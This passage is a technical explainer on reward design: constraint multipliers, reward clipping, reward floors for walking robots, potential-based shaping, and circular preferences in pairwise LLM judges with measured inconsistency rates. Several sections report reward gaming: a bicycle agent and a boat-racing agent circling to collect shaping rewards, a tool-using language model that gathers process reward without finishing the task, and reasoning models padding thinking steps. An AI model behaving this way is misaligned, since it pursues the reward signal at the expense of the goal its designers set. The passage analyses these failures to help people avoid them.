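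brevity + λ × (accuracy − 0.845),

raising the multiplier λ while accuracy is too low and lowering it when accuracy is higher than necessary. It settles around λ = 3, the 3-to-1 ratio of weights at which the two policies tie. The best policy switches there, so the algorithm has to average or randomise to avoid alternating between the two. The constraint also applies only to the average, whereas a threshold inside the reward tests each answer.

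*Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (Jia and How, 2026) compares fixed weights with a multiplier that adapts in a similar way. The method adjusts the paths that an already trained policy proposes, so the results bear on the choice of weights and not on learning from a reward. Each path has a feasibility cost, such as for hitting an obstacle, and a less important preference cost, such as for crossing a lawn. Each adjustment must reduce the feasibility cost at a required rate, and the method picks the allowed direction closest to the one that best serves the preference. If the preferred direction already meets this requirement, the multiplier on feasibility is 0.

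In one test, a robot arm had to move a rod between six fixed obstacles along a requested route. Jia and How varied the fixed weight on feasibility, and separately their adaptive method's own setting, from 0.001 to 1,000. The fixed weight reached 100% success only at 1. Success was 45% at 0.01 and 90% at 10 or more, where the arm also stopped following the requested route. The adaptive method reached 100% at every setting from 0.1 upwards. Because the tested weights were ten times apart, the range that works could be anywhere from very narrow to nearly as wide as 0.1 to 10. Making each adjustment four times as large also changed which weight worked best. Success with a weight of 1 fell from 100% to 56%, below the 73% reached with a weight of 0.1. The adaptive method's success fell to 75% with its setting unchanged.

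A well-chosen fixed weight can do as well as the adaptive method when the costs keep the same scale. On household tasks in which an arm carried objects past obstacles, the fixed weight succeeded 78% of the time and the adaptive method 81%, a difference within the variation between runs. The adaptive method did better on 60 simulated deliveries of very different lengths, where a long route can build up far more lawn cost than a short one. It completed 56 on average, compared with 50 to 51 for the three best fixed weightings, and crossed 2.6 metres of lawn per delivery instead of 6.3 to 6.8. It also drove about 9 metres further on each trip.

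## Clamping rewards at every step, and loops that pay

A game player or a walking robot gets a reward at every step, and its return is the sum of those rewards. Clamping each reward before adding can reverse which of two episodes has the higher return, but clamping only the total can't.

Suppose the clamp limits values to between −1 and 1. One episode contains a single reward of 10 and another contains three rewards of 1, so without discounting their totals are 10 and 3. Clamping the totals makes the episodes tie at 1, but clamping the reward at each step gives the first episode 1 and the second 3. Clamping at each step therefore makes the return depend on how the reward is spread over time, and many small rewards can outweigh one large one.

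### Clipped scores in Atari games

The best-known clamp of this kind comes from DQN, an agent that learned to play Atari video games. Its reward at each frame was the change in the game's score. The first version, in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training. This made it easier to use one learning rate for every game, even though scores differ greatly in size from game to game. However, the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

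The 2015 version clipped rewards to between −1 and 1, which has the same effect on whole-number scores. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) points out that eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man then earns the same reward as eating a pellet, although the ghost is worth at least four times as many points. *Observe and Look Further* (2018) notes that in a bowling game that gives one point per pin, any policy that hits at least one pin would be optimal with clipping. Clipping still worked well overall. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) attributes this to the design of many Atari games, where collecting as many rewards as possible, whatever their size, is a good way to play.

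Later agents could keep the true rewards and rescale what the network had to predict. Pop-Art, the method in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, shifts and scales the network's targets to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained a single agent on 57 games. With Pop-Art, its median score was 110% of human performance with clipped rewards and 101% without clipping. The baseline scored barely 60% with clipping and close to 0% without it, so Pop-Art removed most of the need for clipping.

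*Observe and Look Further* instead squashes the predicted values with an increasing function h, roughly h(x) = √(x + 1) − 1 for positive x. To compute a target, the algorithm undoes the squashing on the next state's value, adds the reward and squashes the result:

target = h(r + γ h⁻¹(value of the next state)).

Squashing turns totals of 10 and 3 into 2.32 and 1, which keeps their order. But when outcomes are random, averaging the squashed values can change the ranking. An even chance of 8 or 0 averages 4, which is more than a certain 3.5. After squashing, the same gamble averages 1, which is less than the 1.12 for the certain 3.5.

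By 2021 this kind of compression had become the dominant way to handle unclipped Atari rewards, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), and the leading agent in *Agent57* (2020) used it. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) still clips training rewards to −1, 0 or 1, but reports the raw game scores.

A clip can also be so wide that it rarely changes the reward and mostly guards against extreme values. *Memory-Efficient Parallel Policy Learning for Collapse-Reactive Retreat via Hybrid Terrain Modeling* (2026) clips a robot's weighted sum to between −50 and 50 at each step, while the term for a fall subtracts only 4.

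### A floor under each step of a walking robot

Training code for legged robots may replace any negative step total with zero. A typical step adds a reward for following the commanded speed and subtracts penalties for power use and jerky movement. Early in training the robot moves badly, so the penalties can outweigh the reward. If every step totals −0.5 and a fall ends the episode, falling after 10 steps gives a total of −5 and staying up for 200 steps gives −100, so the robot does best by falling immediately. With a floor of zero, both episodes earn 0 and falling early no longer helps. Staying up then earns more if any of the extra steps has a positive total.

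The reward for the simulated four-legged Go1 robot in *SafeExplorer* (2026) has such a floor, and in the main experiments the robot receives exactly 0 on the step when it falls. By falling, it therefore loses only the rewards it would have earned by staying up.

The floor also hides how bad a step was. Totals of −0.1 and −5 both become 0, so once a step is below zero, the robot can slam its joints without lowering its reward any further. If every step early in training is below zero, every episode earns 0 and the algorithm has nothing to learn from. The floor can also reverse the ranking of two sequences. Two steps worth 1 and −3 total −2, which is worse than two steps worth 0.2 each, but with the floor the first pair earns 1 and the second earns 0.4.

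An alternative is to multiply the task reward by a factor that shrinks as the penalties grow:

reward = task reward × exp(−penalties).

With a task reward of 1, penalties of 0.5, 3 and 5 give products of 0.61, 0.050 and 0.007. Subtracting the penalties and applying the floor would give 0.5, 0 and 0. The product is never negative, and it still differs slightly between the two steps with the larger penalties. But if the robot earns no task reward, the penalties have no effect.

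*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) addresses a related problem in a training method that multiplies each step's reward by 1 − δ, where δ is a termination probability that rises when the robot breaks a safety limit. If a step earns 1 for the task and loses 3 in penalties, its total is −2. A violation that raises δ to 0.5 changes this to −1, so the robot gets a higher reward for breaking the limit. The paper's solution is to make every term non-negative, for example by rewarding low power use instead of penalising high use, so that a violation can only reduce the return.

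Non-negative rewards suit a robot that should keep walking, but they can cause problems in a task that should end. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* warns that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer episodes or delayed termination. At a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 0.5 per step gives an agent that never finishes a total discounted reward of 50.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

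Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. Randløv (1998) reports in a Danish magazine article, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, that an agent penalised only for falling needed about 500 attempts on average before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

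For the second task, Randløv and Alstrøm at first gave a reward whenever the bicycle headed towards the goal and no penalty when it headed the other way. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It collected reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back. (Some retellings, including *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), have the bicycle circling the goal instead.)

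### Why a potential-based bonus cannot pay for a loop

Ng and colleagues traced well-known faults in reward shaping to bonuses that lack the potential-based form, F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). For the bicycle, Φ could measure closeness to the goal, so moving away would subtract what moving closer had added. When the discounted bonuses are summed around a loop of L steps that starts and ends in state s, the intermediate potentials cancel. The sum is (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s), which is at most zero when potentials aren't negative. Bahrpeyma cautions that single steps around a loop can still earn a positive bonus. The theorem rules out a policy that raises its whole return by looping.

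The proof that the best policy stays the same starts from the Bellman equation for the optimal values Q* of the original task. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + F + γ max over a′ of (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward r + F, with Q* − Φ as its solution. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action remains best. Ng and colleagues' identity also holds for any fixed policy, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. The result holds even if the potential is a poor guide to the goal. The potential can also change during training, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* notes.

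The guarantee covers the best policy but not how training reaches it. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) splits the bonus into progress, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and a small per-step term, (γ − 1)Φ(s′). At a discount factor of 0.99, standing still where Φ = −0.5 gives a bonus of 0.005 per step. Adding 1 to all non-terminal potentials turns this into a penalty of 0.005. Both versions have the same best policies, but PPO learns from individual rewards and short sums of rewards, so it may learn differently from each version.

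### Putting a floor under the bonus

Suppose a designer replaces the negative bonuses with zero because they seem discouraging. An agent can move between a low place with potential 0 and a high place with potential 1. It starts at the low place and can end the episode from either place for a reward of 10. The discount factor is 0.99.

| Bonus | Moving up | Moving down | Value of going up and down forever |
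|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based, γΦ(next) − Φ(now) | 0.99 | −1 | 0 |
| The same with a floor of zero | 0.99 | 0 | 49.7 |
| Without the discount, Φ(next) − Φ(now) | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

A loop of L steps that earns b per round is worth b/(1 − γᴸ) if it repeats forever. With the floor, b is 0.99 and L is 2, so the loop is worth 49.7, compared with 10 for finishing at once. Each extra round earns 0.99 and delays the final reward by two steps, which reduces that reward's value by only 0.2. With a limit of 100 steps, the loop would still be worth 31.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would be worth only 4.7, so the agent should finish at once.

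Clipping gains and losses to the same limit can also create a loop that earns net reward. If a robot climbs three rungs of a ladder, each of which raises its potential by 1, and then falls to the ground, its undiscounted bonuses are 1, 1, 1 and −3, which sum to 0. Clipping each bonus to between −1 and 1 changes the −3 to −1, so the robot gains 2 every time it climbs and falls.

*Fiatlux* (2026), a benchmark in which a humanoid robot climbs a ladder to replace a light bulb, clamps the potential instead. The potential is the robot's progress, kept between 0 and 1, and each step is rewarded by the change in progress. Gains and losses still cancel because each position still has a single progress value. The benchmark also gives each completion bonus only once, since a bonus for a fitted bulb at every step would reward the robot for waiting until time ran out.

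The progress bonus in *Fiatlux* has no discount factor, as in the last row of the table. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) warns that this form encourages an agent to stay in states of high progress instead of finishing. If progress lies between 0 and 1, this can change the difference in total reward between two policies by at most 1. That is small compared with a final reward of 10, but not compared with the reward of 1 that *Robo-Dopamine* gives for completing a task.

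When a neural network predicts the progress, its errors can also mislead the agent. *Event2Reward* (2026) requires predictions to fall when a robot loses progress, for example by dropping an object it had picked up. Otherwise the bonus may reward the step that caused the setback.

### Loops in later systems

In OpenAI's *faulty reward functions*, an agent in a boat-racing game went around in circles instead of finishing the race. Google DeepMind (2020) attributes the loop to a failure of reward shaping. The agent earned rewards for hitting green blocks along the track, and those rewards changed the best policy from racing to circling.

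*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* calculates the value of such a loop for a navigation task. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, including turns, and earns about 0.118 per round under a bonus that isn't potential-based. By the formula above, the loop is worth 0.118/(1 − 0.99⁶), or about 2.0, comparable to the discounted return for reaching the goal. A designer can make the same calculation for any short loop before training.

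Language models can show similar behaviour when they earn rewards for intermediate steps. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a model to edit video with software tools. A second model scored each turn, and training combined this process reward, at a fixed weight, with a reward for the outcome. Late in training, the editing model kept calling tools to gather evidence but often stopped before committing to a final result. After update 30, the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell.

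Lowering the process weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem. On the first three types of task, the model then averaged 0.568, against 0.559 for a model trained on outcomes alone, so the process reward had added little to the final score. As in the bicycle example, intermediate rewards grew at the expense of the goal, but here the model didn't return to exactly the same state, because each tool call added text to its context.

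*Stop Summation* (2025) found a related failure in models trained to reason, which learned to write thinking steps without solving the problem. The training method scored thinking steps much higher than other steps, and summing the step rewards widened the gap. The paper proposes using the minimum of the step rewards instead, because an extra thinking step can't raise the minimum.

### Why a paying loop is not a preference cycle

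These failures don't mean that the preferences are inconsistent. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour and observes that machine learning often delivers what its designers asked for but not what they wanted. In the example with the floor, finishing at once earns 10, finishing after ten round trips earns 17.2, and never finishing earns 49.7. This ranking of episodes is complete and transitive. An agent that loops forever is maximising its reward correctly, so a better learning algorithm would only find the loop more reliably.

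The loop looks like the money pump in the story of the stamp collector, who pays for three swaps and ends up with her original stamp. The agent also ends up where it started, but its return grows with every round, while the collector is worse off by her own standards. The loss falls on the designer, because the agent keeps earning reward without making progress.

Like the collector's circular preferences among her stamps, the designer's bonus can't come from fixed values. Moving up earns 0.99 and moving down loses nothing, whereas differences between fixed values for the two places would add up to zero over a round trip. But the agent receives the bonus as a reward for each move. These rewards add up to one number for the whole episode, so a ranking of episodes by that total can't be circular.

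## When comparisons between answers run in a circle

A reward that gives every episode its own number can't rank episodes in a circle. A judge that picks between two answers doesn't have to score either one, so its verdicts can form a circle even if it follows a fixed and sensible rule.

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, the psychologist Amos Tversky (1969) imagines an employer who uses such a rule to compare job applicants on intelligence and experience. If two applicants' intelligence scores differ by more than some amount ε, the employer picks the more intelligent one. Otherwise the employer treats them as equally intelligent and picks the more experienced one.

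| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2ε | 6ε |
| y | 3ε | 4ε |
| z | 4ε | 2ε |

Applicants x and y differ by exactly ε in intelligence, which isn't more than ε, so x wins on experience. y beats z for the same reason. But z leads x by 2ε in intelligence, so z beats x.

The employer has good reason to ignore small gaps in IQ, because test scores are noisy and a three-point difference may mean nothing. The designer of a coding assistant might ignore small differences in the share of tests passed for the same reason. Suppose three programs pass 80%, 84% and 88% of the tests and score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 on clarity, and the judge ignores gaps of up to five percentage points in tests passed. The first program beats the second on clarity, and the second beats the third on clarity, but the third beats the first on tests passed.

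In such a circle, the order of the comparisons decides the winner. If the judge compares two of the programs and then compares the winner with the third, the third program always wins.

Tversky calls the rule a lexicographic semiorder. In a semiorder, one item counts as better only if it leads by more than a fixed amount. Ties are therefore not always transitive. With a five-point threshold, 80% ties with 84% and 84% ties with 88%, but 88% beats 80%. If A beats B and B beats C, however, A leads C by more than ten points, so A also beats C. A threshold on a single signal therefore can't create a circle of wins. The circle appears when a second signal decides the tied pairs.

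### Do people choose in circles?

Tversky tested the rule on people with five gambles.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave the prize in dollars but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in chance were hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to choose between neighbouring gambles by the prize and between distant ones by the chance of winning. In a preliminary session, 8 of 18 Harvard undergraduates chose this way. These eight returned for five weekly sessions and made each of the ten comparisons 20 times.

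Tversky counted one gamble as preferred to another if a person chose it more than half the time. By this measure, six of the eight participants had intransitive preferences, and the violations were significant for five in his statistical test. One participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time.

In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants. Among the 15 students who passed a similar screening, 31% of the triples were intransitive. Tversky estimated that random variation alone would have produced 20% if the underlying preferences were transitive. So when choices are noisy, the number of circles should be compared with the number that noise alone would produce.

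Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that even a reliable majority circle doesn't show that preferences are intransitive. In their example, a professor always chooses the meeting place nearest to where she has just taught. She teaches in three buildings, and her rankings of the meeting places by distance are ABC, BCA and CAB. Over many weeks, she chooses A over B two thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A, although her ranking on any one day is transitive.

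They propose a stricter test. If every choice comes from some transitive ranking, which may vary from one occasion to the next, the probabilities must satisfy

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

This holds because any ranking that puts x above y and y above z also puts x above z. The participant described above chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% of the time, and a over e only 15% of the time, which gives 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15. That exceeds the limit, but chance could explain it, since each pair was presented only 20 times. Across all the limits for that participant, the p-value was 0.34. Regenwetter and colleagues found that six of Tversky's eight participants exceeded some limit, but only one did so significantly.

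They repeated the experiment with 18 students and no screening, using updated prizes and two further sets of gambles. Of the 54 sets of choices, two violated the limits significantly, both from the same student. In a simulation, the test detected 76.6% of 1,000 randomly chosen alternatives that broke the limits. This average doesn't show how well the test detects mild circles of the kind Tversky predicted.

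A later model comparison supports Tversky for some people. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery, Luckman and a co-author, 2024) fitted two models that can produce circles, a noisy version of his threshold rule and a model that adds up differences on both signals, to Tversky's data and four replications. For two thirds of the participants for whom the models made predictions, a model that predicts circles in majority choices fitted well and better than its rivals. For about 20% of all participants, the model that adds up differences did significantly better than the threshold model. For most participants whose choices strongly supported an intransitive version of that model, Ranyard and colleagues found strong evidence against transitive models, including ones in which the ranking varies.

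So some people probably do choose in circles when an experimenter picks options that bring this out, though how many do is disputed. The dispute is about how people make these choices, and a program that applies Tversky's rule exactly will produce the circle every time.

### Adding up differences instead of scores

There are two ways to compare answers on several signals. A judge can score each answer and compare the totals, or it can compare the answers on each signal and add up the results. Tversky's additive difference model describes the second method. Answer x beats answer y when

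φ₁(x₁ − y₁) + φ₂(x₂ − y₂) + … + φₙ(xₙ − yₙ) > 0.

Each function φ turns a difference on one signal into a contribution to the verdict. It must be continuous and increasing, and φ(−d) must equal −φ(d) so that swapping the two answers reverses the result. (The full model also lets the judge first convert each signal to a subjective value.) If every φ multiplies the difference by a fixed weight, the two methods agree and the model is an ordinary weighted sum. Tversky's threshold rule is a limiting case in which φ₁ is zero up to ε and then jumps.

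Tversky proved when the model is transitive:

- **One signal:** always.
- **Two signals:** exactly when φ₁(d) = φ₂(td) for some positive number t, so the two functions differ only in their units.
- **Three or more signals:** exactly when every φ is linear.

With two signals, using the same curve for both changes the size of the margin but not which answer wins. If both functions are φ, then x wins when φ(d₁) > −φ(d₂), or equivalently φ(d₁) > φ(−d₂). Since φ is increasing, this means d₁ > −d₂, or d₁ + d₂ > 0, which is the same condition as without the curve.

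A third signal removes this protection. Suppose a judge gives large gaps extra importance by cubing every difference, and compares these three answers:

| Answer | Signal 1 | Signal 2 | Signal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| L | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| M | 2 | 0 | 4 |

K minus L is (3, −2, −2), and the cubes add up to 27 − 8 − 8 = 11, so K beats L. L minus M is (−2, 3, −2), so L beats M by the same margin. M minus K is (−1, −1, 4), and the cubes add up to 62, so M beats K. The preferences run in a circle even though the judge applies the same function to all three signals and uses all the information.

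The proof for three signals can be summarised in three steps.

1. By the two-signal result, the units can be chosen so that all three signals share one function φ.
2. Suppose gains of α and β on two signals exactly offset a loss of δ on the third, and gains of α′ and β′ offset a loss of δ′. If ties carry over, gains of α + α′ and β + β′ must offset a loss of δ + δ′. The offsetting loss is therefore a linear function of the two gains.
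3. When one gain is zero, the offsetting loss equals the other gain. So the loss is always α + β, which means φ(α) + φ(β) = φ(α + β). The only continuous functions with this property are linear.

The second step uses ties, but the same failure also produces circles of wins. Suppose x ties with y and y ties with z, yet x beats z. If x becomes very slightly worse and z very slightly better, then y beats x and z beats y, while x still beats z.

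The theorem covers every combination of values the signals can take, so a particular group of answers need not contain a circle. A judge with a curved φ may rank thousands of answers consistently before it compares three whose rankings form a circle.

### Clipping a difference and clipping a signal

Suppose a designer wants to keep a large difference on one signal from deciding too many comparisons. The judge therefore clips the difference on the first signal to between −1 and 1 and adds the difference on the second signal unchanged. The three answers score a = (0, 1.5), b = (1, 0.75) and c = (2, 0) on the two signals. The table compares this rule with no clipping and with a cap on each answer's own first signal. A positive number means that the first-named answer wins.

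| Rule | c against b | b against a | a against c | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.50 | c, b, a |
| Cap each answer's own first signal at 1 | −0.75 | +0.25 | +0.50 | b, a, c |
| Clip the first difference at 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.50 | circle |

With the clipped difference, c leads b by 1 on the first signal and trails by 0.75 on the second, so c wins by 0.25. Likewise, b beats a by 0.25. But when a is compared with c, a wins by 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, because a leads by 1.5 on the second signal and the clip reduces c's lead on the first from 2 to 1.

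Adding up the margins is also a simple check, because differences between fixed scores sum to zero around any loop. The margins in the first two rows of the table add up to zero, but those in the last row add up to 1, so no set of fixed scores could have produced them.

A clip is flat beyond its limit, so it doesn't meet the theorem's condition that φ keep increasing. But if differences beyond the limit still count at, say, 1% of their size, the theorem applies and the circle remains, with a beating c by 0.49 instead of 0.5. A clip that no difference reaches is harmless, because the rule is then linear over all the answers the judge sees.

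Clipping both differences at 1 has a milder effect here. Now a and c tie, while c still beats b and b still beats a. With two signals in the same units and the same clip on both, every win agrees with the unclipped sum, so ties can be inconsistent but wins can't form a circle. With three signals, even identical clips can produce a circle of wins, as these three answers from the coding assistant show:

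| Answer | Tests | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Q | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| R | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

If the judge clips every difference at 0.1, each signal contributes either 0.1 or −0.1, and the sum is a majority vote. P beats Q on tests and brevity, Q beats R on tests and clarity, and R beats P on clarity and brevity.

### Votes between signals

The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785 for voters choosing between candidates. The majority's preferences can form a circle even though each voter's ranking is transitive. Here the signals are the voters. A vote ignores how far apart a signal scores two answers, so the size of that gap can't settle the conflict. If three signals ranked three answers independently and at random, one set of answers in 18 would produce a circle.

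Weighting the votes helps only if one signal outweighs the rest combined. With the coding assistant's weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the tests decide every pair of answers with different test results, and the ranking is P, Q, R. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, any two signals can outvote the third, and the preferences run in a circle again. A weighted sum of the signals' actual values gives a consistent ranking with either set of weights.

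Some training methods normalise each signal within a group of sampled answers, which can work partly like a vote.

### Coarse scales and ties

Coarse pairwise comparisons can be inconsistent even when coarse grades are not. Suppose three answers have true qualities of 3.6, 4.0 and 4.4. A grader that gives whole marks rounds all three to 4, which loses information but is consistent. A judge that compares the answers in pairs might declare a tie whenever the gap is below 0.5. It would then tie the second answer with both of the others but rank the third above the first.

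If the designer then forbids ties, the judge has to decide close pairs by something else, such as length or the order in which it reads the answers. If it uses length, it follows Tversky's rule, with quality as the first signal and length as the second.

Grades and comparisons can also conflict. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, asked language models to grade answers from 1 to 5 and also to compare them in pairs. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the two methods disagreed on 23% of pairs. This figure includes pairs where the judge gave both answers the same grade but preferred one in the comparison, so part of the disagreement arises because the grading scale is coarse.

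### Does combining objectives cause cycles?

Combining several objectives can produce preference cycles in some pairwise verdicts, but not when each answer gets a single score, although cycles are commonly explained that way.

The proof in the first section shows that a fixed formula that scores each answer on its own can't produce a circle, however many objectives it combines. Caps and gates don't change this, because the formula applies them before the comparison, which depends only on which score is higher.

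If the judge compares the answers on each objective and then combines the comparisons, its preferences can run in a circle unless the combination is linear or meets Tversky's condition for two signals. Threshold rules, clipped differences and majority votes apply a nonlinear step to the difference between two answers. Applying that step to each answer's own signal instead removes the circle but may change the ranking, as the capped row of the table for a, b and c shows.

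When a language model compares two answers using a list of criteria, it combines the criteria into one verdict, and nobody knows exactly what formula it follows. A designer who wants to rule out circles can have the model grade each answer separately and store the grades. The stored grades may be wrong, and grading the same answer twice may give different numbers, but a single stored set always produces a consistent ranking. If the model instead grades the answers again for every comparison, circles can return.

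Even a judge with only one objective will sometimes produce a circle by chance if it makes random errors. If it decides each comparison by coin toss, a quarter of all triples are circular on average, because two of the eight possible sets of three verdicts form a circle.

### What the published rates count

Researchers measure inconsistency in language-model judges in several ways, which can give very different figures for the same verdicts. Suppose a judge compares all 15 pairs among six answers, and its verdicts all follow a single ranking except for one, which is reversed. The table shows two such cases.

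| Measure | 1st and 3rd reversed | 1st and 6th reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Triples that form a circle | 1 of 20 (5%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Groups of four that contain a circle | 3 of 15 (20%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Groups of five that contain a circle | 3 of 6 (50%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Fewest verdicts to change | 1 | 1 |

Regenwetter and colleagues make the same point with 102 numbered items, where one reversal can create a single circle or 100 of them, depending on which pair it affects. In their replication, the two sets of choices that significantly violated the limits contained 29 and 46 circular triples, while the sets that didn't violate them contained from 0 to 55. The number of circles is therefore a poor guide to whether a noisy chooser's underlying preferences are transitive.

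*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) introduces a dataset of 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions, and gives the simplest count of circular preferences in language models. The judge must choose one of two answers, and only a full circle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, counts as a violation. The study ran each comparison three times and took the majority verdict.

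Wang and colleagues use a broader definition of inconsistency. They ask for each comparison in both orders and record a tie if the two verdicts differ. A group of answers counts as inconsistent if any three of them form a circle, if X beats Y and Y beats Z but X only ties with Z, or if X ties with Y and Y ties with Z but X doesn't tie with Z. They report that most violations come from ties.

| Study | Judge | What the rate measures | Rate |
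|---|---|---|---|
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | Triples that form a circle | 4.7% |
| | Llama-4 | Same | 12.2% |
| | Gemini 2.5 | Same | 15.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B | Groups of four with a circle or broken tie | 7.2% |
| | GPT-4o | Same | 11.7% |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | Same | 32.4% |

The two rates for GPT-4o measure different things, so they can't show that it was more consistent in one study than in the other. Jahan and colleagues treat a triple as untestable if the same answer wins both of the first two comparisons, because the third verdict then can't complete a circle. If their rates are shares of the testable triples only, a judge that chose at random would have a rate of 33%, not 25%, and the 15.3% rate with the answers in random order would be about 10.7% of all triples.

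Consistency is also a weak indicator of accuracy. GPT-4o matched the human choice 69% of the time and Gemini 2.5 68%, although Gemini's comparisons ran in a circle more than three times as often.

Group size matters just as much in Wang and colleagues' figures. For Llama-3.1-70B, the rate rises from 7.2% for groups of four to 15.2% for groups of five. In a separate test with different questions and prompts, the same model judged factuality, coherence and helpfulness one at a time, and the average rate was 18.3% for triples and 44.7% for groups of four. A judge's inconsistency therefore depends heavily on what it compares.

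Wang and colleagues reduce these rates without further training. For each pair, their method adds up the model's probability for each verdict ("first is better", "second is better" or "tie") across both orders, then picks the verdict with the largest total. The rate for groups of five fell from 15.2% to 4.4% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 54.7% to 17.8% for Llama-3.2-3B. Agreement with the reference verdicts also rose, by about one percentage point for the larger model and seven for the smaller. Part of the improvement may come from recording fewer ties, because the old method recorded a tie whenever the verdict changed with the order. The new method still compares answers in pairs, so circles are still possible.

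### Consistent judges and stable rankings

*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that decide which of two people should get help first. The cases come from housing services for homeless people in St. Louis and from a hospital emergency department. The model must choose one person from each pair, so there are no ties.

They count circular triples from the number of wins. If case i wins sᵢ of its comparisons, then

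circular triples = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2.

In the earlier example with the first and sixth answers reversed, the six answers have 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 wins, so the formula gives 20 − 16 = 4 circular triples. The coefficient of consistency, ζ, is 1 minus the number of circular triples divided by the largest possible number. Six answers can form at most eight, so ζ is 1 − 4/8 = 0.5 here, although 14 of the 15 verdicts are right.

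When the number of cases is large, at most a quarter of the triples can be circular, and a judge who tosses a coin produces the same share on average. A ζ near zero therefore doesn't distinguish a judge whose preferences are systematically circular from one who chooses at random.

Pokharel and colleagues compared three small models. Llama-3-8B had the highest ζ on all four datasets. Qwen2.5-7B had the lowest ζ on three of them, yet its final rankings were the most consistent between runs on all four. The two measures can give different results because one judge can repeat the same circles in every run, while another can produce a different transitive ranking each time. A designer who checks only for circles would miss rankings that change between runs.

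The share of circular triples stayed roughly constant as the number of cases grew. This is evidence against a simple model in which every case has a fixed score, the scores are evenly spaced, and the judge makes mistakes mainly between cases with similar scores. Under that model, the share should shrink towards zero as more distant cases are added. The scores of real cases may cluster, though, so the result doesn't prove that the judge lacks an underlying score.

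### Close answers and changing criteria

The last measure in the table of six answers, the fewest verdicts to change, is the closest to the one used in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025). For each of 650 questions, the judge compares every pair of six answers in both orders, giving 30 verdicts. The paper's measure is the smallest number of these verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. This number also rises when a verdict depends on the order of the two answers, even if there is no circle.

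The order in which two answers are shown can by itself change which one a model picks. In a sample of 1,120 pairs, reversing the order produced inconsistent verdicts 25% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% for Llama-3-8B.

In the easy version of the test, six different models wrote the answers, while in the hard version one model wrote all six. The hard version is closer to reinforcement learning, where the judge usually has to compare several answers from the same policy. Judges were about 200% more inconsistent on the hard version, and even the best, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed to keep consistent preferences in nearly a quarter of the hard cases. Newer judges may do better, but a rate measured on answers from different models will probably understate the inconsistency during training. When people judged complex tasks, reversing the order of the two answers changed their verdict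 on about a third of pairs, and on average at least 6.5 of the 30 verdicts would have had to change for the preferences to be consistent.

Feng and colleagues attribute much of the inconsistency to judges applying different criteria to different pairs. This also happens under Tversky's rule when the deciding signal changes from one pair to the next. When the judge first wrote a rubric for the question, order-dependent verdicts fell by 16.1% and the number of changes needed for a consistent ranking fell by 11.0%. The rubric keeps the criteria the same across pairs, but the judge can still combine them nonlinearly.

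## Normalising signals within a group and changing weights during training

A judge whose criteria vary from pair to pair can produce inconsistent preferences, and so can a training algorithm, even when each answer's signal values are fixed. Some algorithms rescale each signal by how much it varies among the sampled answers, and others adjust the weights during training. Both change how much each signal counts relative to the others, so the ranking of two answers can reverse.

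### Adding first or normalising first

GRPO adds the weighted signals and then normalises the total S within the group:

advantage = (S − group mean of S) / group standard deviation of S.

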